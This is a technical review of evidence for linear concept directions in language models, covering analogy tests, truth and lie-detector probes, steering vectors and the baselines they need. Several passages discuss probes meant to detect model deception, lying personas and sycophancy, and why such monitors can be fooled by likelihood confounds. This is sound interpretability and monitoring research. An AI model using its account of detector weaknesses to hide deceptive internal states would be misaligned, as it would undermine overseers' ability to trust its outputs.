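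### The same weaknesses in tests of concept directions

Each weakness of the analogy test has a counterpart in research on truth, refusal and deception:

| In the analogy test | For concept directions |
|---|---|
| A no-offset baseline finds many of the answers | The wording or likelihood of an answer predicts the label, or steering produces an output that the model was already close to giving |
| Input-word exclusion removes the answers that would usually win | The model has to choose from a fixed list, or researchers keep only the prompts that give clear results |
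| The formula, rescaling and thresholds change the score | The inner product, layer, steering strength, judge and pooled metric change the result |
| Random words are too easy a chance level | Random directions may be too easy a chance level |

This is an argument by comparison, so it suggests where to look for faults but can't show that a particular study has them. There are already examples of each fault, however.

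In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked language models factual questions after instructing them either to be a helpful assistant or to adopt a persona, such as a flat-earther. All the true answers came with the assistant instruction and all the false ones with the persona instruction, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the instruction, without detecting whether the answer was true. To correct this, they made a second version of the data in which true and false answers both follow the persona instruction. They add that several earlier lie detectors were trained on data with the same flaw.

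Likelihood is harder to rule out, because models usually assign higher likelihood to true answers than to false ones. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, trained probes on pairs of wrong answers to science questions, so the probes could learn only which answer the model assigned the higher likelihood. On new questions, the answer with the highest probe score was correct 70 to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The probes succeeded without training on any correct answers, much as Linzen's solvers succeeded without using the offset. Likelihood also confounded steering. In one model, a vector made by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones favoured whichever answer the model already assigned the higher likelihood, even when that answer was wrong.

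Models may still represent truth despite these results, and that representation might be part of what makes true answers likely. But when truth and likelihood agree on nearly every question, a high score doesn't distinguish a truth direction from a likelihood direction.

In a multiple-choice test, steering a model towards a letter can look like steering it towards a meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, made steering vectors from questions in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". A push from "taboo" towards "expected" should make the model favour C over A, but so would a push towards the letter C. They therefore kept the vectors and reassigned the letters. When A, B and C stood for "expected", "taboo" and "normal", steering still favoured the old letters, by 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale. The effect in favour of the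 intended meaning was −0.33, slightly in the wrong direction. On another dataset, about everyday moral judgements, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter. The problem therefore depends on the task, and a test that never reassigns the letters can't detect it.

Von Klinski and colleagues kept a question only if an automatic judge found that all three of their models had answered it correctly as an assistant and clearly falsely in the persona. This filter is reasonable, because a lie detector can't be scored without known falsehoods. But it narrows the result by excluding hesitant or ambiguous answers, which a detector would also have to classify in use.

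Cosines depend on the choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that it also matters where in the model they are measured. Inside the attention mechanism, which lets tokens draw on earlier ones, the weights can be changed in a way that alters the cosines between internal vectors but keeps every output the same, so those cosines aren't determined by what the model computes. This particular change doesn't affect the activations between layers, where researchers usually look for concept directions.

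Steering strength has a similar problem. Some methods rescale their vectors before adding them and others don't, so the same multiplier α can mean pushes of very different sizes. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) proposes making the push a fixed fraction c of the typical length |h| of activations at that layer:

h′ = h + c|h|v̂

The result can also depend on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on Othello games. Linear probes classified pieces as black or white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but as "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy. They argue that a claim about linear representation should name the model, layer, feature and dataset.

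Pooling topics can hide a direction's success as well as its failure. In the imaginary model with statements about Paris and copper, the difference in means has an AUROC of only 0.75 when the topics are pooled, but 1 within each topic.

**Chance levels.** *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used a difference in means as a steering vector to make a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. The vector had a larger average effect than any of 320 random directions scaled to disrupt unrelated text by the same amount. The researchers then made 320 more directions from the original pairs by reversing each pair's difference at random. Four of these had a larger effect than the vector, so it failed a threshold set in advance.

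The second comparison may be too strict, though, because reversing differences at random can leave much of the concept in place. A quarter of the resulting directions had a cosine of at least .5 with the original, and the four that beat it were close to copies of it, all with cosines above .8. Luo and colleagues also found that their automatic judge of open-ended answers agreed too poorly with human raters to be reliable.

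*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a clearer result. The real directions had an average steering gain of .124, while directions made from shuffled labels had almost none. But a shuffled direction is as likely to point backwards as forwards, so we would expect an average near zero. A more informative measure is how often individual shuffled directions come close to the real one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

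"Capital of" links France to one particular city, whereas truth doesn't link a false statement to one particular true statement. The claim about a truth direction may be only that true statements lie on one side of a boundary and false ones on the other. This kind of separation between two groups wasn't relevant to the claim about word relations.

A difference in means doesn't depend on how the examples are paired. Shuffling the partners changes the individual offsets but not their average, μ₁ − μ₀, because each mean is still taken over the same activations. A truth direction used only as a detector therefore doesn't need a high PCS.

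A high PCS would not be enough either. In the imaginary model, going from the false statement to the true one adds (2, 0) for both topics, so the correct offsets have a cosine of 1. With the partners exchanged, the offsets are (−2, −4) and (6, 4), and their cosine is −0.87. Pairing consistency is perfect, but a false statement about Paris still scores higher along this direction than a true one about copper. Permuted pairs give the right chance level for testing whether matched statements differ along a common direction. The main danger in claiming that a direction separates two classes is a confounder that separates them equally well.

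The other major difference is that researchers can test concept directions by intervening on the model, through steering or ablation, while the analogy test only compares stored vectors. Interventions address whether the model uses a feature to produce its output, which Lee and colleagues treat as a separate question. Criticism of an analogy score therefore doesn't apply directly to evidence from interventions.

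Research on speech shows how an intervention can add to the evidence from an analogy test. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, found that in models trained on recorded speech, the vector for the sound "d" minus "t" plus "p" lies close to "b". Their main test checks whether the result is closer to "b" than other sounds are on average, which is fairly easy to pass because "p" already resembles "b". But they also added different multiples of such directions to the models' vectors and turned the results back into sound. For all eight features they measured, including voicing, the acoustics changed in the expected direction as the multiple increased. The resemblance between "p" and "b" can't explain why a larger multiple produces a larger change.

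## Evidence from differences between matched pairs and angles between directions

Park and colleagues ran the closest equivalent of the analogy test for a large language model. They measured whether offsets such as "queen" minus "king" are parallel in LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta. They compared the offsets directly, so closeness to the query word could not inflate the result, and they had no input words to exclude. Their result is good evidence that some classes of words lie in consistent directions from each other, but weaker evidence that the model represents the relation within each pair. Later claims about angles between directions depend heavily on how researchers rescale the vectors.

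### Matched word pairs in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues used the vectors from which the model computes its next-word probabilities, one for each of its 32,000 tokens, each with 4,096 components. They studied 27 concepts: 22 relations from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, such as plurals and capitals, four pairs of languages, and one set of pairs of common and uncommon synonyms. ChatGPT-4 supplied the word pairs for eight of the concepts, including three of the 22 relations. Each word had to be a single token, which ruled out "princess" because it splits into "prin" and "cess". That left 63 pairs for plurals, but only 11 for male and female words and 4 for pronouns and their possessives.

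For each pair, they averaged the offsets of all the other pairs in the concept and measured how far the pair's own offset extends in that direction. For comparison, they did the same with 100,000 random pairs of words. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the offsets of the matched pairs extended substantially further than those of the random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

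They had to leave out the tested pair because an offset always resembles an average that includes it. For N unrelated offsets, the cosine between one offset and the average of all N is 1/√N. This is 0.14 for the 50 offsets in the previous section, and would be 0.30 for the 11 male and female pairs and 0.50 for the 4 pronoun pairs. When the tested pair is left out, the expected cosine for unrelated offsets is 0.

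Even a cosine of 0.14 looks large by the usual standard, which is a comparison with random vectors. The squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so with d components they average 1/d. The cosine of two random vectors therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.14 would be about nine standard deviations above the mean.

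This formula assumes that all directions are equally likely. Word vectors and activations usually vary more along some directions than others, so they behave as if they had fewer components. If all the variation were spread evenly over 100 directions, the standard deviation of the cosine would be 0.1, and a cosine of 0.2 would be unremarkable. Estimating the chance level from the model's own vectors is safer.

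### Why random pairs are too easy to beat

Park and colleagues' random pairs come from the model's own vectors, but they have no classes in common. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, pairs of this kind gave the chance level that was easiest to beat.

The word2vec averages from the previous section allow an estimate of how shuffled partners would do in a test like Park and colleagues'. If the average cosine between offsets is c, an offset's expected cosine with the mean of the 49 others is about c/√(1/49 + 48c/49):

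| Word pairs | Average cosine between two offsets | Expected cosine with the mean of 49 others |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic, correct partners | .198 | .43 |
| Encyclopedic, shuffled partners | .170 | .39 |
| Inflections, correct partners | .295 | .53 |
| Inflections, shuffled partners | .111 | .31 |
| Random words | .000 | 0 |

Countries paired with the wrong capitals would beat random pairs almost as easily as countries paired with the right ones. Beating random pairs is therefore good evidence that capitals lie in a consistent direction from countries, but it doesn't show that this direction leads from France to Paris rather than to Beijing. The numbers for LLaMA-2 may differ from those for word2vec, and inflections would probably do better than capitals, as they do in the table.

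Other researchers have used the stricter comparison. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study of attributes such as gender, age and occupation, in which Guo and others found that the vectors were more consistent with a linear arrangement than when the attributes were randomly reassigned. Repeating Park and colleagues' experiment with shuffled partners would need no new data.

### The causal inner product as a scoring choice

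Park and colleagues did not use ordinary dot products. Since training doesn't fix the scale of the axes, they needed a rule for choosing one. They required concepts that can vary independently to be perpendicular. Language and gender can, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are all words. They also assumed that the language of a word picked at random from the vocabulary tells us little about its gender. This led them to what they call the causal inner product:

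⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Cov(γ) describes how the token vectors γ vary across the vocabulary. Using this formula is equivalent to whitening the vectors and then taking ordinary dot products. Whitening rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. For example, if one axis has been stretched so that the vocabulary varies twice as much along it as in other directions, whitening halves each vector's component along that axis, and vectors that were perpendicular before the stretch become perpendicular again.

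The choice of inner product is a scoring choice, like the choice between 3CosAdd and 3CosMul. Park and colleagues' theorem leaves one free parameter for each dimension. They had no principle for setting these parameters, so they set them all to 1.

Under the causal inner product, most of the 27 concept directions were nearly perpendicular, while the verb relations and the language pairs formed groups with larger cosines. Ordinary cosines were roughly similar in LLaMA-2. In Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, the causal inner product still reflected the concepts' meanings, but ordinary cosines did not.

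The groups are more informative than the many cosines near 0, but some of this pattern would also appear with random vectors. The direction from English to French had a large cosine with the direction from French to German, but a cosine near 0 with the direction from German to Spanish. Let A, B, C and D be four perpendicular vectors of equal length. The steps from A to B and from B to C have a cosine of −0.5 because they share B, while the steps from A to B and from C to D have a cosine of 0. The verb relations also share words, such as "accept", which is in the lists for "accepts", "accepted" and "acceptable".

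Whitening also affects how to interpret the test of matched pairs. In the whitened space of 4,096 dimensions, the offsets of random pairs have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, along every direction, and a typical length of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. A matched pair's offset of that length could extend ten standard deviations along the concept direction and still have a cosine of only 0.16 with it. An offset can therefore be far above chance along the concept direction without being nearly parallel to it.

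Park and colleagues also used their directions to read and steer the model, though only at its last layer. There, both results follow closely from how the model computes its output. If h is the final activation and u₁ and u₀ are the vectors of two words, then

log(probability of word 1 / probability of word 0) = h·(u₁ − u₀)

The direction from French to Spanish is an average of such word differences. Spanish passages should score higher along it than French ones if the model expects Spanish words to follow Spanish text. Park and colleagues found this with Wikipedia passages, while the direction from male to female did not separate the two languages.

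Similarly, adding a vector a to h changes the log ratio by a·(u₁ − u₀) in any passage. Adding enough of the male-to-female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king", without changing the relative probabilities of "king" and "King". These results support a direction that is consistent across words, but they aren't evidence about how earlier layers compute whether the text is about a king or a queen.

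### Nonsense categories with the same geometry

Many concepts, such as being an animal, have no natural opposite and so no matched pairs. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to such concepts. They reasoned that making animal words more likely should not change the relative odds of mammal and bird words. The vector for "animal" should then be perpendicular to both "bird" minus "mammal" and "mammal" minus "animal". The vectors for sibling categories should form a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each category, such as a triangle for mammals, birds and fish. They reported both patterns in Gemma-2B, using whitened token vectors.

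Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that almost any set of words would produce these patterns. They ran the original code on five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each. One began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". The nonsense categories gave the same kind of perpendicular plot and polytope as the animals. Real categories also did this when the team replaced the model's token vectors with random, untrained ones.

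Their explanation is that whitening pushes token vectors towards being perpendicular to each other, and that the rest is arithmetic. Take four perpendicular vectors of length 1 for "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". Let a parent category contain all four words and a child category only the first two, and represent each category by its average:

| Vector | Components |
|---|---|
| Parent | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |
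| Child | (½, ½, 0, 0) |
| Child minus parent | (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼) |

The dot product of the first and last rows is 0, so the vectors have the predicted geometry although the categories are meaningless. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular. But random vectors with that many dimensions have cosines of only about 0.02, which is close enough to 0 to produce a similar plot. The polytopes are even less surprising, because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and random points in thousands of dimensions practically never do.

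Golechha and colleagues also tested opposite emotions. Words for joy were scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although one might expect them to have negative values. Park replied that this plot did not use a direction for joy. When Park estimated both directions from the same word lists, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the chance value of 0.02. The cosine between "sadness" and "sadness" minus "joy" was 0.68, far from the 0 predicted for a parent and child. The emotions are therefore a poor example of vectors being perpendicular when they shouldn't be. The objections based on nonsense categories and untrained vectors don't depend on this example.

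### What the added baselines show

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper added several. The first baseline replaces each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between the parent and "child minus parent" is then far from 0. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that high dimensionality alone could not explain the perpendicular vectors they had found.

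Lee and colleagues point out that this comparison is nearly trivial. If c and r are unrelated, c·r is about 0, so (c − r)·r is about −|r|². For vectors of equal length, this gives a cosine of about −0.71. Subtracting r and then comparing the result with r therefore produces a large negative cosine whether or not the real parent is meaningful.

The second baseline, which is more informative, shuffles the token vectors, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "sandwich". At first the shuffled vectors were perpendicular too. The researchers explained this with the same arithmetic as in the toaster example, since the parent category includes all the child category's words. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of the words, so that the parent's sample no longer included all the words in the child's. The real vectors stayed close to perpendicular, while the shuffled ones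 moved to cosines of around −0.2.

This difference is real but may have a simple cause. An average of random vectors consists entirely of chance variation, and subtracting the parent from the child leaves the parent's variation with its sign reversed. For a child with half of the parent's words, a calculation with perpendicular vectors gives a cosine of about −0.24. Words in a real category also have something in common, so chance variation matters less. The result is therefore clearer evidence that the categories are real than that hierarchies have a special geometry.

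Another test in the revised paper gives more direct evidence for real categories. The researchers used 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and measured how far the other 30% extended along it. On a scale where a perfect member of the category scores 1 and any other word scores 0, the held-out words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. With shuffled vectors, the held-out words also scored close to 0. Verb categories and a second model, LLaMA-3-8B, gave similar results.

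So the directions extend to new words, which shouldn't happen with nonsense categories. The test is somewhat easier than it sounds, because the lists include plurals and capitalised forms, and a random split can put "dog" in one part and "Dogs" in the other. Keeping all forms of a word in the same part would remove this advantage.

The perpendicular hierarchy also disappeared when the researchers skipped the whitening. But whitening can help to find meaningful structure. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that without whitening, the features that a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks vectors down into a small number of learned features) found in the token vectors had no coherent meaning. Still, perpendicular vectors are weak evidence of meaningful structure after whitening, because whitening tends to make vectors perpendicular.

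This line of work still provides evidence that many word categories, and the differences between some classes of words, have consistent directions at the model's output. The angles between directions add little to that evidence unless they differ from the angles found for made-up categories treated in the same way.

### Matched texts for safety concepts

None of these experiments tested truthfulness or deception, because the method needs single words. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give the example "The earth is flat", which is false even though no single word in it is false. They add that even when word pairs exist, they can be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and in rank in a pack of cards.

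Nguyen and Leng therefore compare whole prompts. If h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are the activations for the truthful and untruthful prompts in pair i, their direction is proportional to

Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ) / |h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ|

Dividing each difference by its length stops a few large differences from dominating the sum. A second version uses whitening to measure the lengths. Both versions assume that the differences are scattered around a single direction, but the formula returns a direction even if they are not, so a separate measure is needed to check whether the differences point in similar directions.

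*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measures agreement by the cosine between each difference and the resulting steering vector. It reports that vectors steered more strongly and reliably when the differences agreed more closely. Agreement is therefore a useful diagnostic, but it has the same chance level as for word offsets. With the 250 training samples used in the paper's experiments, unrelated differences would have a cosine of about 0.06 (1/√250) with their own mean. Differences can also agree because all the positive texts share a style or format.

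In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) controlled for one cue of this kind. They tested 16 models on matched harmful and safe statements. Some pairs differed only by the word "not", while others were worded independently, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In the pairs that differed only by "not", about half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones contained the word, so a probe could not predict the label from that word alone.

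They added "Yes" or "No" to each statement and trained a probe without labels, using only the requirement that the two versions should receive opposite and confident scores. They then calculated how far the scores contradicted each other:

contradiction = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

Here p is the probe's score, which Sadiekh and colleagues interpret as a degree of belief. If each "No" score is 1 minus the "Yes" score, the contradiction is 0.20 when the "Yes" scores are 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and 0.77 when they are 0.85 and 0.88.

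As a control, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the contradiction score in the larger models by 0.322 on average, compared with 0.073 between the two ways of wording the pairs. A probe that only detected an extra word in the sentence would not produce this result. But a probe for social approval would, since removing "not" usually changes whether people would approve of a statement as well as whether it is harmful.

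The comparison also left out models in which the probe never reached 62.5% accuracy. Among the larger models, only about half of the layers exceeded that level, and 28% reached 75%. The scores measure what the probe does with each pair, not whether the differences between harmful and safe statements are parallel.

### Angles between safety directions

Researchers also compare directions estimated separately. If two datasets yield similar directions for the same behaviour, the result is less likely to be an accident of either dataset. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies this to faithfulness, or whether a model's written reasoning reflects what led to its answer. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors derived from three kinds of cue had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, while a vector from a fourth kind was unaligned with them.

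These cosines are far above the value for random vectors, but that is again the easiest baseline to beat. The vectors for all four cues came from the same set of exam questions, so a shared format could explain part of the similarity. It doesn't seem to explain all of it, because the fourth vector came from the same questions and still pointed in a different direction. When the researchers compared datasets instead of cues, most vectors had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91, but one from a very early layer aligned with none of the others. A low cosine between vectors from different layers may therefore reflect the choice of layer as much as the concept.

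Different methods can also give different directions on the same data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of probe for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations, and treats cosines well below 1 as a sign that the directions differ. This is a stricter test of agreement than checking whether the cosine is above chance. For vectors with 4,096 components, a cosine of 0.5 is about 32 standard deviations above the average for random vectors, but only a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

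Neither standard shows what a direction does in the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* therefore separately measures the cosine between two behaviour directions and how steering one behaviour affects the other, then tests whether the cosine predicts the effect.

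## Evidence from probes that separate true from false answers

Even if a probe separates true statements from false ones with 80 or 90% accuracy, its accuracy needs to be compared with that of predictors that use no information about truth before it can count as good evidence for a truth direction. The most important such predictor is likelihood, which usually correlates with truth. Linzen made a similar comparison for word analogies, testing the standard solver against solvers that ignored the offset. This weakened the evidence for constant offsets that the standard solver's accuracy had seemed to provide.

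### Early truth probes and their baselines

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on a model's activations for 6,084 true and false statements about six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They always tested it on a topic left out of its training. At the best of five layers, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B, two open models from Meta. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe, so its accuracy doesn't show that the models represent truth as a linear direction.

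The probability a language model assigns to a sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. For example, OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates". To cancel these effects, Azaria and Mitchell compared the probability of each statement after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that". This method was right only 56% of the time, so their classifier clearly beat it, but the baseline was easy to beat.

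Azaria and Mitchell also shuffled the labels, and accuracy on the training data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%. The classifier therefore couldn't just memorise arbitrary labels, but a classifier that detected plausibility rather than truth would pass the same check. The classifier labelled about 70% of 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7B as true, although only 48.6% were. Azaria and Mitchell suggested that it might class any plausible sentence as true.

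Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using labels. They completed each question with "Yes" and with "No", and trained a linear probe to make this quantity as small as possible:

[p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + min(p(Yes), p(No))²

Here p is the probe's probability that the completed text is true. The first term requires the two scores to be opposite, and the second requires them to be confident, as in the later work by Sadiekh and colleagues. Across ten datasets and five models, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

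This method finds a direction but doesn't identify which end means "true". Burns and colleagues therefore scored both labelings on each test set and kept the better score. With 400 test questions, coin flips scored this way would average about 52%, so the choice itself adds little to accuracy. A greater concern is that a feature correlated positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another would appear accurate in both.

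Their best evidence that the probe wasn't just tracking likelihood came from misleading prompts. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the UnifiedQA model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe was evidently not just repeating the model's output. But the misleading prompts hardly affected most of the other models, which therefore provided little further evidence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) recounts later criticism that truth probes may detect commonly held beliefs rather than truth, and that probes trained without labels fail when truth is not the most prominent feature of the data.

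### What Marks and Tegmark's likelihood check rules out

Marks and Tegmark used simple statements for which truth and likelihood sometimes disagree. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country to which LLaMA-2-70B gives the highest probability is France, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability therefore changed sign when they added "not":

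| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | .85 |
| Spanish words and their translations | .95 |
| Cities, with "not" | −.63 |
| Spanish words, with "not" | −.89 |

They then trained probes on 10,000 pieces of text that made no factual claims to tell whether each text ended with the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These likelihood probes were accurate on the Spanish translations but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. A direction for probable text is therefore not enough to explain truth probes that work on both kinds of dataset.

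The check rules out that a probe tracks the probability of the wording, but not that it tracks some other kind of likelihood. A model can give a high probability to the text "Paris is not in France" and still answer "false" when asked about it. A probe could instead track the answer the model would give, which would also agree with the truth on negated statements.

One result also remained unexplained. Marks and Tegmark computed a difference in means from the likelihood data and added it to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false translations. The model's judgements moved 70% of the way to those it gave for true translations, compared with 85% for the best truth direction. For shifts from true to false, the figures were 54% and 97%. They point out that the test used only Spanish translations, where truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated.

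### Answer mass and the aligned and conflicting pairs

Yu and colleagues measured the likelihood of an answer, whatever its wording. They define the mass of an answer a to a question q as the total probability of all the continuations y that give this answer:

m(a) = Σ P(y | q), summed over every y that gives the answer a

Suppose a model has to multiply 6 by 7, and its possible continuations have these probabilities:

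| Continuation | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "48" | 0.30 | 48 |
| "42" | 0.25 | 42 |
| "The answer is 42" | 0.25 | 42 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | Other |

The most likely single continuation is "48", but the answer with the most mass is 42, at 0.50. For multiple-choice questions, Yu and colleagues calculated mass from the model's scores for the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options so that a preference for one letter or position would largely cancel out.

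Each probe read the activation at the last token of a single candidate answer placed after the question. For training, the researchers selected pairs of one correct and one wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one in the *aligned* condition and much less in the *conflict* condition. It was the positive example in both.

The aligned and conflict conditions should give similar results if a probe learns to detect correctness. A probe that detects mass instead would learn from the conflict condition that low mass means a correct answer, and should then choose badly on ordinary questions. The researchers tested both kinds of probe on the same new questions, using four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and three datasets covering school science, social bias and safety. Their baseline chose the answer whose tokens had the highest average log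 probability. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the aligned probes beat this baseline and the conflict probes fell below it.

For the probes trained only on wrong answers, mentioned earlier, they took the wrong answers with the most and the least mass from each of 100 questions. The table gives the percentage of new questions on which the probe's top-scoring answer was correct:

| Model | Science: log probability | Science: wrong-answer probe | Safety: log probability | Safety: wrong-answer probe |
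|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0 | 78.0 | 55.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4 | 81.0 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6 | 69.7 | 45.0 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4 | 83.3 | 51.7 | 66.7 |

The wrong-answer probe is the counterpart of Linzen's ONLY-B, since it tends to return the answer the model already gives the most probability mass, which is often the right one. Its large lead over log probability isn't surprising, because log probability measures only one wording, like "48" in the example, while the probe learned to rank whole answers. Choosing the answer with the most mass would be a stronger baseline.

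*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computed a difference in means between correct and wrong answers from only 50 questions. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, scoring answers by this direction gave the right answer to 61.1% of the science questions, compared with 41.0% for log probability. Across five models, the direction's largest lead over log probability on factual tests was 32 percentage points. But wrong-answer probes beat a similar baseline by up to 28 points, so a lead of this size is little evidence that the direction represents correctness rather than mass.

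The lead was larger (38 to 52 points) on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Probability mass is a less natural explanation there, since a model that repeats a misconception gives more mass to the wrong answer. But true and false answers may differ in wording, so it would be useful to train a classifier on the text of the same 50 questions.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that consistent differences can be uninformative. When they subtracted the activation for a question without any answer, instead of the activations for wrong answers, the differences were far more consistent. But the resulting direction picked the right answer only 26 to 35% of the time in three small models, compared with about 25% for guessing. The differences were consistent because adding any answer, right or wrong, changes the activation in much the same way. Countries paired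 with the wrong capitals also had fairly parallel offsets, for a similar reason.

### One steering vector with opposite effects

In the steering half of their study, Yu and colleagues averaged the differences between Gemma-3-4B's activations for correct and wrong answers. They added the resulting vector while the model processed new questions about social bias and safety, and measured how much the log probability of each answer changed. The answer that was already more likely gained more, whether it was correct or wrong.

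A vector that raises the probability of whichever answer the model already prefers can appear to make the model more truthful. Suppose adding the vector multiplies the log odds between two answers by 1.5. An answer with a probability of 60% would rise to about 65%, and one with 40% would fall to about 35%. If the correct answer starts at 60% on eight questions out of ten and at 40% on the other two, its average probability rises from 56% to 59%, but the model's first choice doesn't change on any question. Counting how often the correct answer moves from second place to first would distinguish this effect from a real gain in truthfulness.

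But this experiment is also limited, because the researchers built the vectors only from questions on which the correct answer had more probability mass. The vectors therefore point towards both correct answers and likely ones. The result shows that likelihood can account for the effect of a vector made in this common way, but the researchers did not test a vector built from equal numbers of aligned and conflicting pairs.

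### Does likelihood replace truth as the explanation?

Yu and colleagues conclude that directions for correctness, bias and safety reflect how a model distributes probability over its answers. That is a reasonable reading of their results, but likelihood is harder to separate from truth than closeness is from plurality. The probability a model gives an answer may depend on a calculation about whether the answer is true, whereas the closeness of "bananas" to "banana" isn't a judgement about grammatical number.

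In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% are correct, so more probable answers are more often true. Ravfogel, Yehudai, Linzen and colleagues (2025) show one way training could produce this link in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. In their data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. A small model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of the text that followed.

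The conflict condition also provides limited evidence. It uses questions on which the model assigns more probability to a wrong answer than to the right one, often because the model has the fact wrong. A probe that measured the model's estimate of what is true would also rank the wrong answer higher on these questions. Training that probe to rank the right answer higher would reverse it, as happened in the experiment. The results from the wrong-answer probes fit this explanation too, since the model may assign more probability to a wrong answer because it computes that the answer is more likely to be true.

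Other findings suggest that truth probes depend on much of what produces the model's output. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a truth probe trained on the first turn of a conversation and left unchanged after the user's reply. Its readings in Qwen2.5-7B moved with the answer that the model kept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that removing the components shared by a truthfulness probe and text generation in Gemma-2-2B reduced the probe's score by 93%. A probe that always follows the output would be no use for detecting when a model outputs one thing while its activations represent another as true, which is the crucial case for safety.

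A reversed probe does not rule out a separate truth direction either. On aligned pairs, truth and answer mass predict the same labels, so the probe may use whichever is easier to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) used a task in which the relation between a model's action and the truth depended on whether the model was dealing with an ally or a rival. In later layers, a probe trained only on the ally cases ranked the rival cases in reverse, while a probe trained on both ranked both correctly, usually with an AUROC of 1.000. The prompt stated the relevant fact, so this second probe may have read a stored copy of the input. The same remedy would still suit the answer-mass experiment, with a probe trained on aligned and conflicting pairs together and then tested on questions where the model favours a wrong answer.

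Most of the answer-mass experiments used multiple-choice questions, and the results for free-form mathematics were weaker. The researchers sampled 128 solutions to each problem from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and estimated each answer's mass from how often it appeared. In the conflict pairs, the wrong answer appeared about 102 times on average and the correct one 26 times. Even so, the conflict probe chose a correct solution for 70.7% of 188 new problems, compared with 78.7% for the aligned probe, which is a drop of 15 problems and not a reversal. However, the probe may have contributed little to the 70.7%, because a model that usually solves such problems would score well if one of its solutions were picked at random. In a separate comparison on the same kind of problem, both probes beat the baseline for Gemma-3-4B.

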